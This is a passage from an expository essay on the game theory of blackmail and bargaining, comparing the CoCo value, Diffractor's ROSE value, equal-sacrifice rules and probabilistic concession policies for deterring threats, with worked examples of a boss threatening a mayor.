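This repair is weak because a game can have many such fallbacks. In the earlier game between programs, one equilibrium gave the boss everything, at (20, -10), and another gave the mayor everything, at (0, 0). Choosing between them by a public coin toss, fair or weighted, is also a correlated equilibrium. The fallback could therefore be any mixture of the two outcomes, including the midpoint, and the repair doesn't determine which.

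The payment can also jump when the boss's motives barely change. Suppose a newspaper would buy the story, so that release earns the boss $1 instead of costing him $1. He would now publish if talks failed. Agreeing would save the two men $99 in total, so the boss gets his $1 plus half of that, or $50.50. A $2 change in his payoff raises the payment from nothing to slightly more than the CoCo value would have given him when release cost him $1. If release is worth $0 to him, he is indifferent, and the payment can be anything from $0 to $50.

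One commenter on the post suggests using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. If agents always reach agreement, nobody observes a breakdown, so the commenter would allow occasional failures and use their results. This would reward a boss whose many predecessors had published after a refusal, since the fallback would again be (-1, -100) and the payment $49.50. Another commenter suggests bargaining over the fallback itself. Each round might leave less to argue about, until one side would rather give way than keep thinking, but nobody has shown that the rounds narrow the choice.

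### When only one agent can act

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value, needs no choice of fallback and avoids the jump. In the money version, where the boss chooses what happens and the mayor can only pay, the boss's value is the most he could get by choosing whatever is best for himself. The mayor's value is the highest joint total minus the boss's value.

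If releasing the secret costs the boss $1, he can get at most $0 without a deal, so the mayor pays nothing. If he could sell the secret to a newspaper for $5, the mayor pays $5, or in practice a cent more, to make silence better than selling. The harm to the mayor doesn't affect the payment as long as it is greater than the newspaper's offer.

| Release is worth, to (boss, mayor) | CoCo payment | Payment with an equilibrium fallback | ROSE payment |
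|---|---|---|---|
| (-1, -100) | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, -100) | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1 |
| (5, -100) | 52.5 | 52.5 | 5 |
| (5, -1000) | 502.5 | 502.5 | 5 |

This removes the boss's reason to look for a more damaging secret, but it gives him more reason to look for a buyer. Each extra dollar a newspaper offers him earns him a dollar under ROSE, compared with 50 cents under the CoCo value. A boss who taught himself to enjoy ruining mayors enough to value it at $60 could collect $60.

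The rule can also leave honest sellers with a loss. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to his one customer or throw it away. The bread is worth nothing to him, so its ROSE price is about a cent, which doesn't cover the $1 he spent on ingredients. He can avoid this by phoning the customer before he bakes, when he could still save the dollar by not baking. She would then agree to $1.01. If she has only an even chance of wanting the bread, she could promise $2.02, to be paid only if she wants it.

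The owner of the rare object from the earlier trade example would get £9 from a collector who values it at £1,000. The rule doesn't distinguish blackmail from trade, because both the blackmailer and the seller get only what they could have obtained without the other party. That is the right result for blackmail, but many people would think £9 is too little for the collector to pay.

### Why the boss gets exactly that amount

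Diffractor shows that this is the only possible rule for the one-sided case if five axioms hold:

- Each agent gets at least as much as it can guarantee for itself.
- Adding a copy of an action the boss already has changes nothing.
- The agents don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for both.
- Extra actions never lower the boss's value.
- Free buttons that destroy either agent's payoff don't change the settlement.

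The fourth axiom is a limited form of the one that Diffractor rejects. It is safe here because the mayor has no actions except paying. The proof of the CoCo value needs the axiom for both men, because one step adds a button for the mayor and then removes it.

When the boss can sell the secret for $5, the proof starts with an easier game. The boss can either stay silent, with payoffs of (0, 0), or press a button that gives him $5 and costs the mayor $5. He can guarantee himself $5 by pressing the button, and the mayor can limit his loss to $5 by refusing to pay anything more. Their payoffs can total at most 0, so (5, -5) is the only settlement that gives both men what they can guarantee.

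Suppose the boss also has free buttons that destroy as much of either man's payoff as he likes. By the fifth axiom, the settlement is still (5, -5). Adding the option to sell the secret, which yields (5, -100), doesn't change the settlement either, because he could already produce that result by pressing the special button and destroying another $95 of the mayor's payoff.

Finally, removing the special button and all the destructive ones leaves the original game. The boss has lost actions, so his value can't be more than $5. He can still guarantee himself $5 by selling the secret, so his value is exactly $5. Since the men don't waste anything, the mayor gets -$5.

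The proof depends mainly on the fifth axiom, which formalizes the idea that you shouldn't reward someone for bringing a gun to a negotiation, because he would then have a reason to bring it. Someone who thinks bargaining power includes the power to destroy will reject the axiom, and the proof gives him no reason to accept it.

### When both agents can act

If both agents can act, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. The agent with the initiative commits to a strategy, assuming the other will respond in its own best interest. It then offers the other just enough to make it choose the response that is best for them jointly. It can extract the best joint total available after its own move, minus the most the other could have obtained alone.

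In symbols, let *u₁* and *u₂* be the two agents' payoffs and *s₁* and *s₂* their strategies. The most that agent 1 can extract is:

*E₁* = max over *s₁* of [max over *s₂* of (*u₁* + *u₂*) - max over *s₂* of *u₂*]

*E₂* is the same with the agents swapped. The agent without the initiative accepts that the other must get at least this much, proposes the best joint plan overall, and keeps the rest. If *T* is the best joint total, averaging over the coin toss gives:

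Agent 1's value = ½*T* + ½(*E₁* - *E₂*)

Agent 2's value = ½*T* + ½(*E₂* - *E₁*)

This is the CoCo formula with a different contest, in which each agent's score is the surplus it can extract rather than how far ahead it can finish. A free button that destroys $1,000 of the mayor's payoff doesn't improve the boss's score. It lowers both the joint total and what the mayor could get alone by $1,000, so the difference between them stays the same.

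If the newspaper offers $5, the boss can extract $5 when he has the initiative. The mayor's figure is -$5, because he has to pay the boss $5 to keep him quiet. Half the difference between the two figures is $5, as before.

The formula also shows where the earlier proof of the CoCo value breaks down. That proof began with a boss who could only publish and a mayor who had a button that stopped him. In unadjusted dollars, pressing the button gave the boss $49.50 and cost the mayor the same amount. The ROSE value also gives this boss $49.50. His value falls to $24.75 when he gains the option to stay silent, which breaks the axiom about extra actions for him. Removing the mayor's button then lowers the boss's value to 0 and raises the mayor's to 0, which breaks the axiom for the mayor. However, the agent with the initiative never regrets having more actions.

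The agent without the initiative can see the probabilities in the other's strategy, but not the resulting choice. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins $1 from Bob if they match and loses $1 if they don't. Or she can pass and take $0.50 from him. If each could see the other's actual choice when going second, Alice would get $0.50 going first and $1 going second. Her average would be $0.75, but the most she can guarantee herself in the ordinary game is $0.50. If she sees only Bob's probabilities, he can choose heads or tails with equal probability, and she can do no better than pass.

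Assuming that the second agent simply does what is best for itself avoids the regress of policies about policies. Diffractor stops the regress at the lowest level because it seems to be the only one at which neither side tries to extort the other. That is a reason to want agents to think this way, but it doesn't show that they will. Diffractor lists deriving the rule from more basic assumptions about agents as an open problem.

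Groups of three or more are harder to handle. Diffractor first tried treating every coalition as one large player and giving each member its average contribution to the coalitions it might join, as Shapley's method does. This fails in an example where a shared house contains a bomb, which counts as a player and loses $1 if it doesn't explode. No coalition wants the bomb as a member, since the other members would have to pay it, so the formula gives it a value close to -$1. The bomb can guarantee itself $0 by exploding, so it explodes and destroys the house.

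The final version puts the players in a random order of initiative and lets each one claim the value it adds when it joins the players before it. Each player then gets at least what it could guarantee alone, and no more than the highest payoff it could get without side payments. Both limits are 0 for the bomb, so the residents pay it exactly $1, however valuable the house is. For games without money, Diffractor has defined a corresponding solution but has not proved that every such game has one.

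### Threats with conditions attached

The fifth axiom covers only harm that the boss can inflict whatever the mayor does, but a blackmailer's threat is conditional, since he will do the harm only if the target refuses. Diffractor acknowledges that ROSE doesn't fully resist such threats.

Suppose the mayor could do a favour worth $8 to the boss, at a cost of $10 to himself. Without a threat, he wouldn't do it, and both men would get $0. Now suppose the boss commits to publishing unless the mayor does the favour. If the boss has the initiative, the mayor's best response is to comply and lose $10. The best joint total is then -$2, which is $8 more than the mayor's payoff, so the boss can extract $8. The mayor can extract nothing when he has the initiative. The boss's ROSE value is therefore $4, and the mayor pays him $4 to drop the demand.

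This is half of what the boss would have gained from the favour. It doesn't change if exposure would cost the mayor $1,000 instead of $100, whereas the CoCo payment would rise from $49.50 to $499.50. Diffractor considers this a large improvement because the boss gains nothing by making an already sufficient threat worse.

The formula is much less of an improvement when the boss can demand cash. Suppose he commits to publishing unless the mayor pays him $100. Under the formula, he can extract $100 if he has the initiative, and the mayor can extract nothing in return, so the boss's value is $50. If exposure would cost the mayor $1,000, the boss could demand $1,000, and his value would be $500. The payment still depends only on what the boss hopes to gain, but that can be as much as the mayor would lose from exposure.

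Diffractor proves that making payments an ordinary part of the game, instead of something the agents arrange on the side, doesn't change the ROSE value as long as nobody can attach conditions to them. If payments are ordinary actions, it is hard to see why a blackmailer could make his threat depend on a favour but not on a payment. The ROSE payment of $0 in the money version therefore relies on leaving out the action that makes it blackmail, which is threatening the victim unless he pays.

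Removing all conditional commitments would be too crude, because a conditional threat can look just like a conditional bonus. "I will publish unless you pay" and "I will stay silent if you pay" describe the same policy. Telling a threat from a bonus requires a baseline, which brings back the problem of deciding what would have happened otherwise.

Diffractor later announced a candidate successor to ROSE, then found it had the same weakness. Diffractor reported that a second candidate provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, though much work on it remained. If the proof holds, the problem lies with ROSE rather than with threat-resistant rules in general.

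### The running game as a bargaining problem

So far, the mayor's ROSE payment has depended on which actions the boss can commit to. We can also treat the running game as a pure bargaining problem. The men must agree on the share *t* of threats that the boss makes and the mayor concedes, and if they don't agree, the secrets come out.

For problems of this kind, ROSE begins with the most each man could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. The boss's maximum is 20, because the mayor would rather concede every time than face exposure. The mayor's maximum is 0, because the boss would rather stay quiet than carry out his threat. Each man then gives up the same amount from his maximum, measured in an imaginary currency.

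The exchange rate comes from the available agreements. Concessions raise the boss's utility by 20 for every 10 they take from the mayor's, so one unit of the mayor's utility counts as two of the boss's. The boss gives up 20 - 20*t*, and the mayor gives up 2 × 10*t*. The two losses are equal when *t* is 1/2, so the payoffs are (10, -5), the midpoint compromise.

The table compares this with the earlier solutions. As before, carrying out the threat costs the boss 1.

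| Cost of exposure to the mayor | Nash's *t* | Kalai-Smorodinsky *t* | ROSE *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Under ROSE, increasing the threat stops helping the boss once the mayor would lose 10 from exposure, as much as from conceding, because the disagreement point then no longer limits what the boss can demand. With a weaker threat, a disagreement point can still protect an agent from excessive demands. If the mayor would lose only 5 from exposure, for example, the mayor would concede at most half the time, so the boss could get at most 10 instead of 20.

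The mayor is better off than under Nash's solution, but he still concedes to half of the threats. This version makes exposure the result of disagreement, which gives the boss a conditional threat from the start. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead, the mayor won't accept any *t* above 0, and ROSE gives him everything he wants. The rule reduces how much the size of the threat matters, but it doesn't settle whether the threat should count.

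The mayor does worse in the money version. The boss could demand up to $100 before the mayor preferred exposure, and the mayor could demand up to $1 before the boss preferred to publish. If both give up equal amounts from these maximum demands, the mayor pays $49.50, as under the CoCo value. If exposure cost $1,000, the mayor would pay $499.50. In the running game, the mayor's loss is capped because the boss has only one small favour to ask for, but demands for cash have no such limit.

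The running game has only one ROSE point, but other bargaining problems can have several. Each is at least as good for both agents as a coin toss between their favourite outcomes, which limits their disagreement, but they may still prefer different points. Diffractor suggests treating the choice between points as a new bargaining problem and applying the rule again. Diffractor expects the disagreement to shrink quickly with each round but hasn't proved that it does, and an obstinate agent could still threaten to wreck everything over the last small difference.

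### How division rules affect arming

Diffractor complained that the CoCo value encourages agents to acquire threats. Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining rules less ambitious than ROSE. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two agents who both claim a piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns improve an agent's chance of winning a fight for the land, but leave less labour to work it. Once armed, the agents divide the land by a rule they both knew in advance.

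The agents always prefer dividing the land to fighting over it because the model assumes diminishing returns to land. Half the land for certain produces more than an even chance of getting all of it or none. The guns change the payoff each agent would expect from a fight, and therefore the bargain it can demand.

Anbarci and colleagues compare three bargaining rules. "Split the surplus" gives both agents the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. "Equal sacrifice" gives both the same loss relative to their ideal, the most each could get with the other still willing to settle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls between the two.

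When the agents have the same resources, they arm most under split the surplus, less under Kalai-Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under all three rules, so the extra guns under the first two are wasted. Both agents are therefore best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split the surplus.

Under the split-the-surplus rule, an agent who builds one more gun directly increases his claim, and the other agent shares the loss because there is less to divide. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, the labour he diverts to the gun lowers his own ideal, and the gun helps him only indirectly. He now expects more from a fight, so he will settle only for a larger share, which lowers the other agent's ideal.

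The two agents in this result are equals, unlike the boss and the mayor. For unequal agents, Anbarci and colleagues relied on numerical examples. They found that only substantial differences between the agents can leave no rule that both prefer, and that neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both. They left out Nash's solution because it was hard to compare analytically, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky.

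*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a follow-up that adds trade between the two sides, includes Nash's solution and finds that it always leads to some arming. When the gains from trade are large, either the equal-sacrifice rule or the split-the-surplus rule can support peace without arming, and Nash's solution is then worse than the other rules. When the gains are small, the agents arm under every rule.

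ROSE is closely related to equal sacrifice. Both make the agents give up equal amounts from their best possible outcomes, but ROSE takes its exchange rate from the available agreements, while equal sacrifice compares the payoffs directly. If we treat the two agents' units in the running game as equal, equal sacrifice sets 20 - 20*t* equal to 10*t*, so *t* is 2/3. Like the ROSE figure, this stays the same if exposure lowers the mayor's payoff by 1000 instead of 100.

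In the money version, with release as the disagreement point, the split-the-surplus, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-sacrifice rules all give a payment of $49.50. Each dollar one man gives up goes to the other, so equal gains and equal sacrifices result in the same payment. The advantage of equal sacrifice in the arming model depends on diminishing returns, which a blackmailer who takes cash doesn't face in the same way.

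The guns in the model also differ from the boss's file because the winner of a fight gets the land, so an agent may have a good reason to fight even when fighting wouldn't help it bargain. The model therefore supports the general point that rewarding threats encourages people to invest in them, but it doesn't test a rule against pure blackmail.

### Why would a stronger agent accept the rule?

Two agents who can both prepare threats have a reason to agree in advance on a threat-resistant rule. In the earlier example, where either man could compile a file for $20, both did so under the CoCo value and each ended up $20 poorer. Under a rule that gives files no weight, neither would compile one. But if only the boss could compile a file, he would make $29.50 under the CoCo value and nothing under the new rule. If he didn't yet know whether the mayor could compile one too, he would prefer the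 new rule only if he thought the chance was above about 60%. A boss who already has the only file has no reason to agree to the new rule.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that an amoral agent would rather not compromise. It might commit to demanding almost everything and fighting if refused. It would try to make this commitment without letting its opponent's choice influence it, because if it waited to learn the opponent's demand, it would lose the chance to influence that demand. The opponent has the same incentives, and an opponent who gave in for the sake of peace would be exploitable. On this view, even if a bargaining rule is fair, or everyone would benefit from following it, the agents may not follow it.

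A society might make breaking the rule costly. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which bargaining norms are easiest to sustain when agents can impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer can be Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of money or something else, depending on the means agents are assumed to have. This doesn't support threat-resistant rules in general, but it suggests that the rule a society can maintain depends partly on how much a powerful agent would lose by ignoring it.

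The mayor can also adopt the rule without the boss's consent. He can commit to paying only what the boss could get for the secrets elsewhere, whatever conditions the boss attaches to his threat. A boss with no other buyer then gets 0 by staying quiet and -1 by publishing. If he foresees the mayor's policy and hasn't already committed to carrying out his threat, he stays quiet. The rule is then a policy of refusal with an exception for genuine alternatives, and as with simple refusal, the outcome depends on who commits first.

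The exception is useful to the mayor, because if he refused to pay a boss who had a real offer of $5, the boss would sell the secret and the mayor would lose $100. But the mayor has to know what the offer is worth, and Diffractor leaves open how to extend ROSE to agents with private information. A boss with no buyer can claim that a newspaper has offered him $60, and a mayor who believes him will pay $60 for a secret the boss would never have published.

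## How often a target can give in without inviting threats

A mayor who never pays gives the boss no reason to threaten him, but he loses 100 whenever a threat comes anyway. He can reduce that loss by sometimes paying, as long as he pays so rarely that threatening him still isn't worthwhile.

Suppose the mayor commits to conceding with probability *p*, and the boss knows this. A threat then earns the boss 20 with probability *p* and costs him 1 with probability 1 - *p*. His average payoff is:

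20*p* - (1 - *p*) = 21*p* - 1

This is negative when *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. In general, if a concession is worth *r* to the blackmailer and carrying out the threat costs him *c*, the target can safely concede with any probability below *c*/(*r* + *c*). The table applies this formula to some of the earlier examples.

| Case | *r* | *c* | Target must concede less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
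| Boss and mayor | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| The same, but the threat costs the boss as much as he stands to gain | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Alice threatens Bob | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Alice threatens Bob, who has his own button | 1,000 | 2,500 | 71% |
| The blackmailer whose program would ruin her along with Fiona | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

If the boss loses nothing by the threat, the formula gives 0, so the mayor can never pay without inviting threats. Even then, if the mayor always refuses, the boss breaks even and might go ahead out of spite. The first of the three conditions given earlier for a workable threat, taken from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, is a high ratio of possible gain to possible loss. The formula also quantifies this condition.

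The target's losses don't appear in the formula. If the mayor lost 1000 from exposure instead of 100, the boss would make the same calculation and the limit would still be 4.8%. The larger threat would only change how much more the mayor loses by refusing than by conceding, from 90 in the running game to 990.

The mayor gains very little by sometimes giving in. If he concedes as often as the limit allows and is still threatened, he loses 95.7 on average instead of 100. Fiona, the functional decision theorist who always refuses, could gain far more. If her blackmailer weighs the odds, she can pay 999 times in 1,000 and the blackmailer will still lose money on average by threatening her. Her average loss when threatened falls from $1,000,000 to about $2,000. She can gain more than the mayor because carrying out the threat would hurt her blackmailer as much as it would hurt her, while the boss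 would hardly suffer from carrying out the threat against the mayor.

In the money version, where releasing the secret costs the boss $1, the limit depends on how much he demands.

| Boss's demand | Mayor must pay less often than | Mayor's average loss at the limit, if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $50.50 |
| $9 | 10% | $90.90 |
| $99 | 1% | $99.99 |

The boss can't profit by asking for more, because the mayor refuses larger demands more often. Under the CoCo value, the boss could profit by finding a worse secret, but here he can't. A worse secret still makes it harder for the mayor to keep to his policy when he is threatened.

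### Unfair offers

The idea of sometimes accepting bad terms comes from work on fair division. In Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One agent finds that the other will cooperate in only three rounds. If the first agent still cooperates in all four, it gets 9 and the other gets 14.

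Accepting would get the first agent more than 8, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, since otherwise everyone who reads its code will offer it the same deal. It could still accept something like 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent. That is unfair by its own standard, but the other agent also gets less than the 12 it would have got from a fair deal, so it has no reason to exaggerate what it is owed. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

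In the discussion of that post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme in which each agent receives what the other considers its fair share. If one agent thinks (12, 12) is fair and the other thinks (11, 13) is, they get 11 and 12. A commenter objected that neither agent's claim would then affect its own payoff, so an agent could reduce the other's share without reducing its own. The commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other side when they are otherwise indifferent. Even a very small penalty for unfair claims would deter them.

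*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies the principle to a game in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the responder should accept slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. If the offer is $1, the proposer keeps $9 when the responder accepts, so the responder should accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

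A responder who rejects every offer below $5 would also encourage fair offers. But two such players would get nothing if one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. Under the probabilistic rule, they would almost always reach a deal. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which quotes a later version of the rule from Yudkowsky's fiction, emphasises that a rejection isn't meant as retaliation, because a low offer may be an honest mistake.

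If we judge only by the payoffs, a responder who promises to reject low offers is also making a threat. The responder differs from a blackmailer because of a claim about fairness, that the proposer was never entitled to more than $5. The rule assumes such a claim, and Yudkowsky calls the method for finding the fair division "magical" because he has no account of it.

To apply the rule to blackmail, the mayor has to decide what payoff, *f*, the boss is fairly due. He should then concede with a probability slightly below (*f* + *c*)/(*r* + *c*). If *f* is 0, which is what the boss would get by leaving him alone, the limit is the 4.8% we started with. A mayor who thinks the midpoint compromise is fair would set *f* at 10 and could concede up to 52% of the time. The rule can discourage the boss from seeking more than the mayor considers fair.

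### From offers to threats

A later online post extends the rule to threats and commitments in general. The target works out what a fair outcome would be and gives in just rarely enough that the other side would have done better to accept that outcome. The post's main example is a game of chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, they get nothing. The post treats a coin toss to decide who swerves as the fair outcome, which would give each driver an average of 2.

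If one driver commits to going straight, the post recommends that the other swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then gets 1.85 on average, which is less than 2, so he gains nothing by committing. The driver who follows this advice loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerves for a committed driver.

The post concludes that smart agents will seldom threaten each other, and that a target can give in to most of the threats that do arrive. The second conclusion depends heavily on the example, because the rule lets a target give in often only if the person making the threat would lose a lot by carrying it out. The drivers have equal leverage, and the committed driver would lose 20 times as much in a crash as he hopes to win. The boss would lose only a twentieth of what he hopes to win, so the mayor can give in less than 5% of the time.

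The boss can lower even this small limit by making his threat less certain. The mayor prefers to concede whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%, so the boss could commit to publishing after only 20% of refusals. The boss would then lose an average of 0.2 per refusal instead of 1, and the mayor's limit would fall from 4.8% to 1%. But the mayor would lose an average of 20 by refusing, only 10 more than by conceding, so he would find it much easier to hold out.

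The post's advice to a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs is never to give in. A target with partial information can give in with a probability low enough to be safe on any plausible estimate of those payoffs. If the mayor knows only that the boss would lose at least 1 by publishing and gain at most 99 from the favour, the mayor should concede less than 1% of the time.

But the mayor needs to know at least that the boss would be worse off for carrying out the threat. One commenter points out that somebody who follows the advice carelessly will ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The bank is giving a warning, like the boss with a newspaper buyer, and no rate of refusal will deter either of them. The advice is right only for blackmail, and a mayor who knows nothing about what the boss stands to gain or lose can't tell blackmail from a warning.

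### Stones and boulders

Some opponents will not respond to the target's policy. The post describes a stone with "Threat" written on it and recommends treating it like any other threatener, even though its behaviour does not seem to depend on the target's response. A target who considers only what an opponent does, not how it works inside, will have fewer stones thrown at him.

A commenter objects that a person can see only a stone, whose payoffs are unknown, so the post's advice seems to be never to give in. Yet a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling into the road, or a charging animal too stupid to think about how the driver reasons. If people make exceptions for boulders and animals, a clever opponent has a reason to become as much like one as possible.

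The reply is that "stone" meant a player with fixed behaviour and known payoffs. A driver should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall, but shouldn't give way to a boulder that somebody made because drivers swerve for boulders. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. In his examples, a proposer facing a robot that someone designed to reject any offer below $9 should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, but nobody should reject the harvest from a field because the yield is unfair.

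Another commenter notes that a blackmailer can send a messenger who is unable to back down, instead of making himself unable to. Companies do something similar when they give customer service staff no authority to change the terms. This case is fairly easy to answer, because the target can apply the rule to whoever sent the messenger and will collect the gains. A boss who has permanently made himself unable to back down is harder to deal with, for the same reason that bosses who pose as fanatics are.

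No one has derived the rule from a formal decision theory, as Yudkowsky says. A critic of the later post argues that updatelessness isn't enough to derive it, since the blackmailer can commit in the same way as the target. The critic accepts that something, such as cooperation among targets, might break this symmetry in targets' favour, but thinks other things could break it in the blackmailer's favour.

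### A blackmailer who is already committed

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who hears the responder's odds of accepting and replies that he locked in a low offer before he knew whom he would be playing. The responder can still roll dice to decide whether to accept, but this can't change that offer. It could only influence future proposers, or proposers who would have locked in a low offer if they had expected the responder to accept it.

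The mayor has the same problem on a larger scale. Earlier we found that he should prefer always refusing to always paying if fewer than 10% of bosses would threaten him regardless. If he instead pays at the 4.8% limit, his average loss per threat is 95.7, and the break-even share of such bosses rises only to about 10.4%. Paying occasionally therefore barely reduces his losses from bosses who can't be deterred.

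### A blackmailer who misjudges the target

Even a slight suspicion that the mayor will give in can lead the boss to threaten him. If the mayor would never pay but the boss thinks there is a 5% chance that he will, the boss expects to gain 0.05 from a threat and makes it. To be safe, the mayor has to convince him that the chance of refusal is above 95%. If the boss stood to lose as much from the threat as he would gain from the concession, any chance of refusal above 50% would be enough to deter him.

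Giving in almost as often as the limit allows is therefore unwise. If the mayor cuts his rate of giving in from 4% to 0, his average loss per threat rises from 96.4 to 100, but his total loss falls if this reduces the number of threats by more than 3.6%. It probably would, since a simple rule of never paying is easier to believe and leaves less room for error. Another comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation* makes the related point that announcing odds gives an optimistic opponent an excuse to make a low offer and hope to get lucky.

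Concessions are also hard to interpret afterwards. Suppose the mayor says he pays 3% of the time. The local bosses mostly believe him but think there is a 1% chance that he actually always pays. They put the overall chance of a concession at about 4% and leave him alone. Then one rash boss threatens him anyway, and the mayor rolls his dice and happens to get a result that means he pays. The others should now think there is about a 25% chance that he always pays, which raises the overall chance of a concession to about 27% and gives each of them a good reason to threaten him.

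A public dice roll would avoid this, because everyone would see that the mayor paid by chance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a small experiment with such odds at a financial technology company. An employee told a manager that the chance of staying was 100% after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't watch the roll and turned down an offer to make it verifiable. That is fine between colleagues, but a blackmailer would be foolish to trust the mayor's report of a private roll. One commenter warned that announcing such odds would permanently damage trust in most workplaces.

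People may even seem to give in when they haven't. In the comments on *Blackmail, continued*, another of Armstrong's posts, a doctor in Finland describes relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless an elderly patient goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor doesn't give in, but in a couple of cases the relatives wanted what the doctor would have decided on medical grounds anyway, and the doctor worried about the signal sent by agreeing.

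The mayor should also roll only once for each secret and keep to the result. If he rolls again each time the boss repeats a demand, the boss can ask 21 times before publishing and have a 64% chance of getting his favour. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* makes a similar point about trade. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize them if they can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

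### How many threats must a refusal deter?

If a threat arrives despite the mayor's policy, refusing costs him 90 more than conceding. Each later threat that his refusal deters saves him the 10 he would have lost by conceding to it. He therefore has to deter nine threats to break even. (The payoffs here must cover a single encounter. If the -10 already included the cost of attracting more blackmailers, we would be counting that cost twice.)

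If refusing would deter only half of the later threats, there have to be 18 of them for it to be worthwhile. If a new boss would otherwise appear every year forever, refusing is worthwhile only if the mayor discounts the future by less than about 11% a year. An elected mayor with one term left and a single enemy can't expect to recover his losses by deterring later threats. He can justify refusing only by the threats his policy prevented before this one, which is the argument Schwarz rejects.

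A large company or a government is in a better position. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers a single target facing many possible extortionists, such as a government and the various groups that might take hostages. The target has a strong reason to refuse, even when refusing could do it great harm, because giving in would encourage the rest. The extortionists have no other targets to impress, so they gain little by carrying out a threat after a refusal. The evidence on ransoms bears on whether refusals deter enough later threats in practice.

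### When other targets are watching

The calculation changes if one boss threatens many mayors. Armstrong's extortionist, who has twenty targets, is glad to punish one who resists, and in the running game a small effect on the other mayors is enough to make this worthwhile. Suppose the boss is going to threaten nineteen other mayors anyway. Each additional concession raises his payoff by 21, from -1 to 20. Exposing the first mayor lowers his payoff by 1, so he breaks even on average if it makes each of the others just over a quarter of a percentage point more likely to concede.

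The boss's effective cost *c* is then zero or less, so the formula no longer gives the first mayor any safe rate of concession. Even refusing every time doesn't deter the boss, and it may attract him, since a mayor famous for never giving in makes an impressive example.

*Blackmail, continued* applies this to plea bargaining in the United States. On Armstrong's account, prosecutors threaten defendants with a huge list of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, prosecutors must occasionally try a defendant who refuses and win an absurdly long sentence. A defendant who announces that he will reject any such offer therefore makes himself a natural choice for that trial. Armstrong concludes that even an ideal updateless agent must sometimes give in.

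He notes two ways defendants could escape these threats in a more rational world. If every defendant refused, prosecutors would have no reason to make the threats. If everyone could read everyone else's mind, other defendants would understand that they can't infer their own prospects from the punishment of a committed refuser, so prosecutors would leave refusers alone.

In practice, refusers must identify themselves to the blackmailer, and, as one commenter points out, the other targets must believe that he can tell who the real refusers are. Otherwise they will see him let someone off and start refusing too. A boss who knows that a particular mayor will never pay may still expose that mayor to stop the others from copying him.

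Refusers also gain little when there are few of them. If the boss can't tell the mayors apart, or threatens everyone out of habit, he cares only about the overall rate of concession. He loses by threatening everyone only if more than 20 in 21 mayors (about 95%) refuse. One commenter imagines ten refusers alongside a thousand ordinary targets. With the payoffs in the running example, the boss would gain 20,000 from the ordinary mayors and lose 10 on the refusers.

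### Can targets act together?

If the payoffs are in dollars, twenty mayors could do better with a common fund to compensate anyone the boss exposes. If they all concede, they lose $200 in total. If they all refuse and the boss gives up after exposing one of them, they lose $100, or $5 each after compensating the victim. If he exposes two before giving up, they lose as much as if they had all conceded, and if he exposes three, they lose more.

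A commenter on *Blackmail, continued* suggests such a fund, whose members clearly signal that they belong. Another commenter proposes rewarding whichever target would lose least by refusing. If one mayor would lose only $30 from having his secret exposed, the others would like the boss to start with him, though the boss would presumably rather start with someone else. Still, compensation makes it less useful for the boss to make an example of a mayor, because others who know that the fund will cover their losses have less reason to be frightened by what happened to him.

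Getting the mayors to contribute is difficult. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each mayor would like the others to finance the resistance while he pays the boss or waits for the threats to stop. According to the essay, the most vulnerable agents are likely to contribute most, since they have the most to gain.

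This kind of free-riding can hurt the blackmailer instead. In a variant from the essay, Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If she threatens all ten at once, each may refuse, either hoping that the others will pay or fearing that he will pay and lose his money anyway because someone else refused. Alice may then collect less than she would from Bob. But if she can threaten the ten separately and they don't defend one another, they are probably easier to exploit than Bob. The essay leaves open which effect is stronger.

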